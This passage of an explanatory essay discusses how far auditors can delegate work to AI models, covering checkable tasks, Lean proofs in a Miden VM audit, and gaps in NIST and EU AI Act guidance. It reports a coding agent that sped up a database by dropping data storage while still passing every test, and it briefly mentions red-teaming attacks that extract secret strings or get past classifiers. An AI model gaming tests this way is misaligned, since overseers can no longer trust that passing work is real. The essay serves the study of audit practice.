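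The benefit depends on how the team arranges the review. The team could group findings by subject, so that an auditor can avoid a topic or prepare for it. It could also have people read only a sample of the obvious failures, but a judge model would then decide which failures were obvious, and its mistakes would matter more. A program can confirm some results, such as whether an attack revealed a secret string, without anyone reading the conversation.

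### Delegating what can be checked

That kind of result suggests that an auditor can give even an unreliable model tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. A wrong answer wastes time, but the check keeps it out of the report. Crucible's website, for example, could instantly confirm a stolen secret, whether a person had needed 12 messages to get it or a program had needed 614.

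*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes an audit that relied heavily on this rule. Dahlgren works for Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells audits. The firm has some interest in showing that AI works well, because it also runs a joint project with OpenAI to find flaws in open-source software. The audit examined the Miden virtual machine rather than an AI system. This software runs programs and produces a mathematical guarantee that they ran correctly. Part of it was written in a new low-level language that had almost no tools to help people read it.

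In the six months before the code was ready, the auditors had AI agents build the missing tools. The agents made an aid for navigating the code, a decompiler that translates low-level instructions into a more readable form, and a program that searches for suspicious patterns. With these tools, the auditors found that the software accepted one input without checking it, which could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from account holders.

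The decompiler is an example of a moderately well-checked tool. A wrong translation would mislead the auditors, so they limited the tool to the part of the language it could translate correctly. One company's model wrote the code and another's reviewed it. After each new feature was added, agents translated a random set of procedures and compared the results with the originals. Every error they found became a permanent test. Because agents made these comparisons, they could have missed the same error repeatedly.

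The agents also built a version of the virtual machine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and produced 95 proofs about the code. This kind of check is much stronger. It works as follows:

1. Someone states exactly what a piece of code should do. A procedure that tests whether a number is zero should answer "yes" for zero and "no" for every other number.
2. An agent writes a proof that the code does this for every possible input.
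3. Lean checks each step of the proof and rejects it if any step fails.
4. A person checks that the statement in step 1 captures what the code is for, and that the version in Lean behaves like the real machine.

The agent can make any number of mistakes in the second step without harming the audit. Formal proofs of software's security properties used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

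A working demonstration can help people review a single flaw quickly. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their firm's own AI auditor found a critical flaw in a cryptographic library. It supplied a detailed report and a small program that exploited the flaw, so people needed only a very quick look to decide that the developers should know. People then worked out which projects the flaw affected and handled the disclosure.

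The fourth step can still go wrong. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed every test because everyone took storage for granted and no test checked it. A proof has the same weakness, since it covers only the property that someone wrote down. Axiom, a company that generates such proofs, has people review whether the formal statement matches the intention and leaves only the proof to the computer.

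The checking software can have faults too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows the proof checker Lean displaying checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the core that checks proofs, and a newer version of Lean fixes it. Such faults are a smaller worry than a careless reader, because many people use the same checker and one repair fixes it for all of them.

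### Why judgements about harm rarely work this way

For most of its requirements, the shopping company can hand over part of the checking but not all of it:

| Requirement | What a program can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the customer's budget | Whether the price exceeds the stated limit | Whether a cheap product that needs an expensive accessory counts |
| Don't invent specifications | Whether each figure appears in the product data | Whether "powerful enough for most laptops" is a specification |
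| Give everyone the same advice | Whether the recommendation changes when only the customer's age does | Whether a difference is unfair or sensible |
| Don't make medical claims | Whether the answer names an illness or a medicine | Whether the answer implies a benefit without naming one |

The questions in the last column are hard to automate partly because the company has never decided how to answer them. Once it does, it can move some of them to the middle column, for example by deciding that the price includes accessories. But a rule precise enough for a program to apply may no longer match the harm it was meant to prevent. A chatbot could avoid naming any illness on a list and still tell a worried customer that a capsule "keeps your numbers where your doctor wants them".

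A program also can't confirm harm from a transcript that omits the customer's health and what they did next. Reasonable people disagree about how serious such a risk is, as the psychiatrists and compliance experts in earlier studies did. A second opinion can reveal that disagreement but can't settle it the way Lean settles whether a proof is valid.

As in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, the hardest conclusion to check is that there is nothing more to find. Lean can rule out exceptions because the code follows rules that people can write down completely. Nobody can yet write down such rules for a chatbot's answers, so the auditor can only check a random sample of what the model passed over and estimate how much the model missed.

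The results in favour of automation involve goals that somebody set in advance, such as revealing a secret string or getting past a classifier, and success is fairly easy to recognise. Models are beating people at finding things that people can then verify. The company should let a model search for prices over budget, invented figures and answers that change with age, and should expect it to do this better than its one auditor. The auditor's time is better spent on the last column of the table, on samples of conversations that the model cleared, and on deciding whether the chatbot is ready for release.

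### What official texts leave open

Official guidance gives little help in choosing between people and models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary Generative AI Profile (2024) lists red-teaming by the general public, by experts, by a mixture of both, and by people working with generative AI. It notes that red-teaming led by generative AI can cost less than human red-teaming alone, and that the two may be suited to finding different types of harm, but it does not specify which types. It also advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before acting on them, whoever produced them.

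The European Union's AI Act is more specific about who must do an assessment than about how. Article 27 requires certain organisations, including public bodies, to carry out the fundamental rights assessments that AFRIA was built to help with. They must identify the groups at risk, the likely harms and what they will do if those harms occur, and then notify the authorities of the results. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to simplify compliance.

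That phrase could cover either a web form that skips irrelevant questions or a generative model that drafts the answers. With a form, the organisation still works out the answers itself, but a model may get the law wrong, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when AFRIA used it to identify the rights at stake. The article makes the organisation responsible in either case, but doesn't specify how much of a drafted answer a person must check.

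Leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. This leaves a similar gap, because an obligation to hire an auditor does not determine how much of the work the auditor may give to a model. The companies could fill the gap with contracts that require the auditor to name the models used, mark the findings that a person has verified, and report the error rate in a random sample of what the models cleared.
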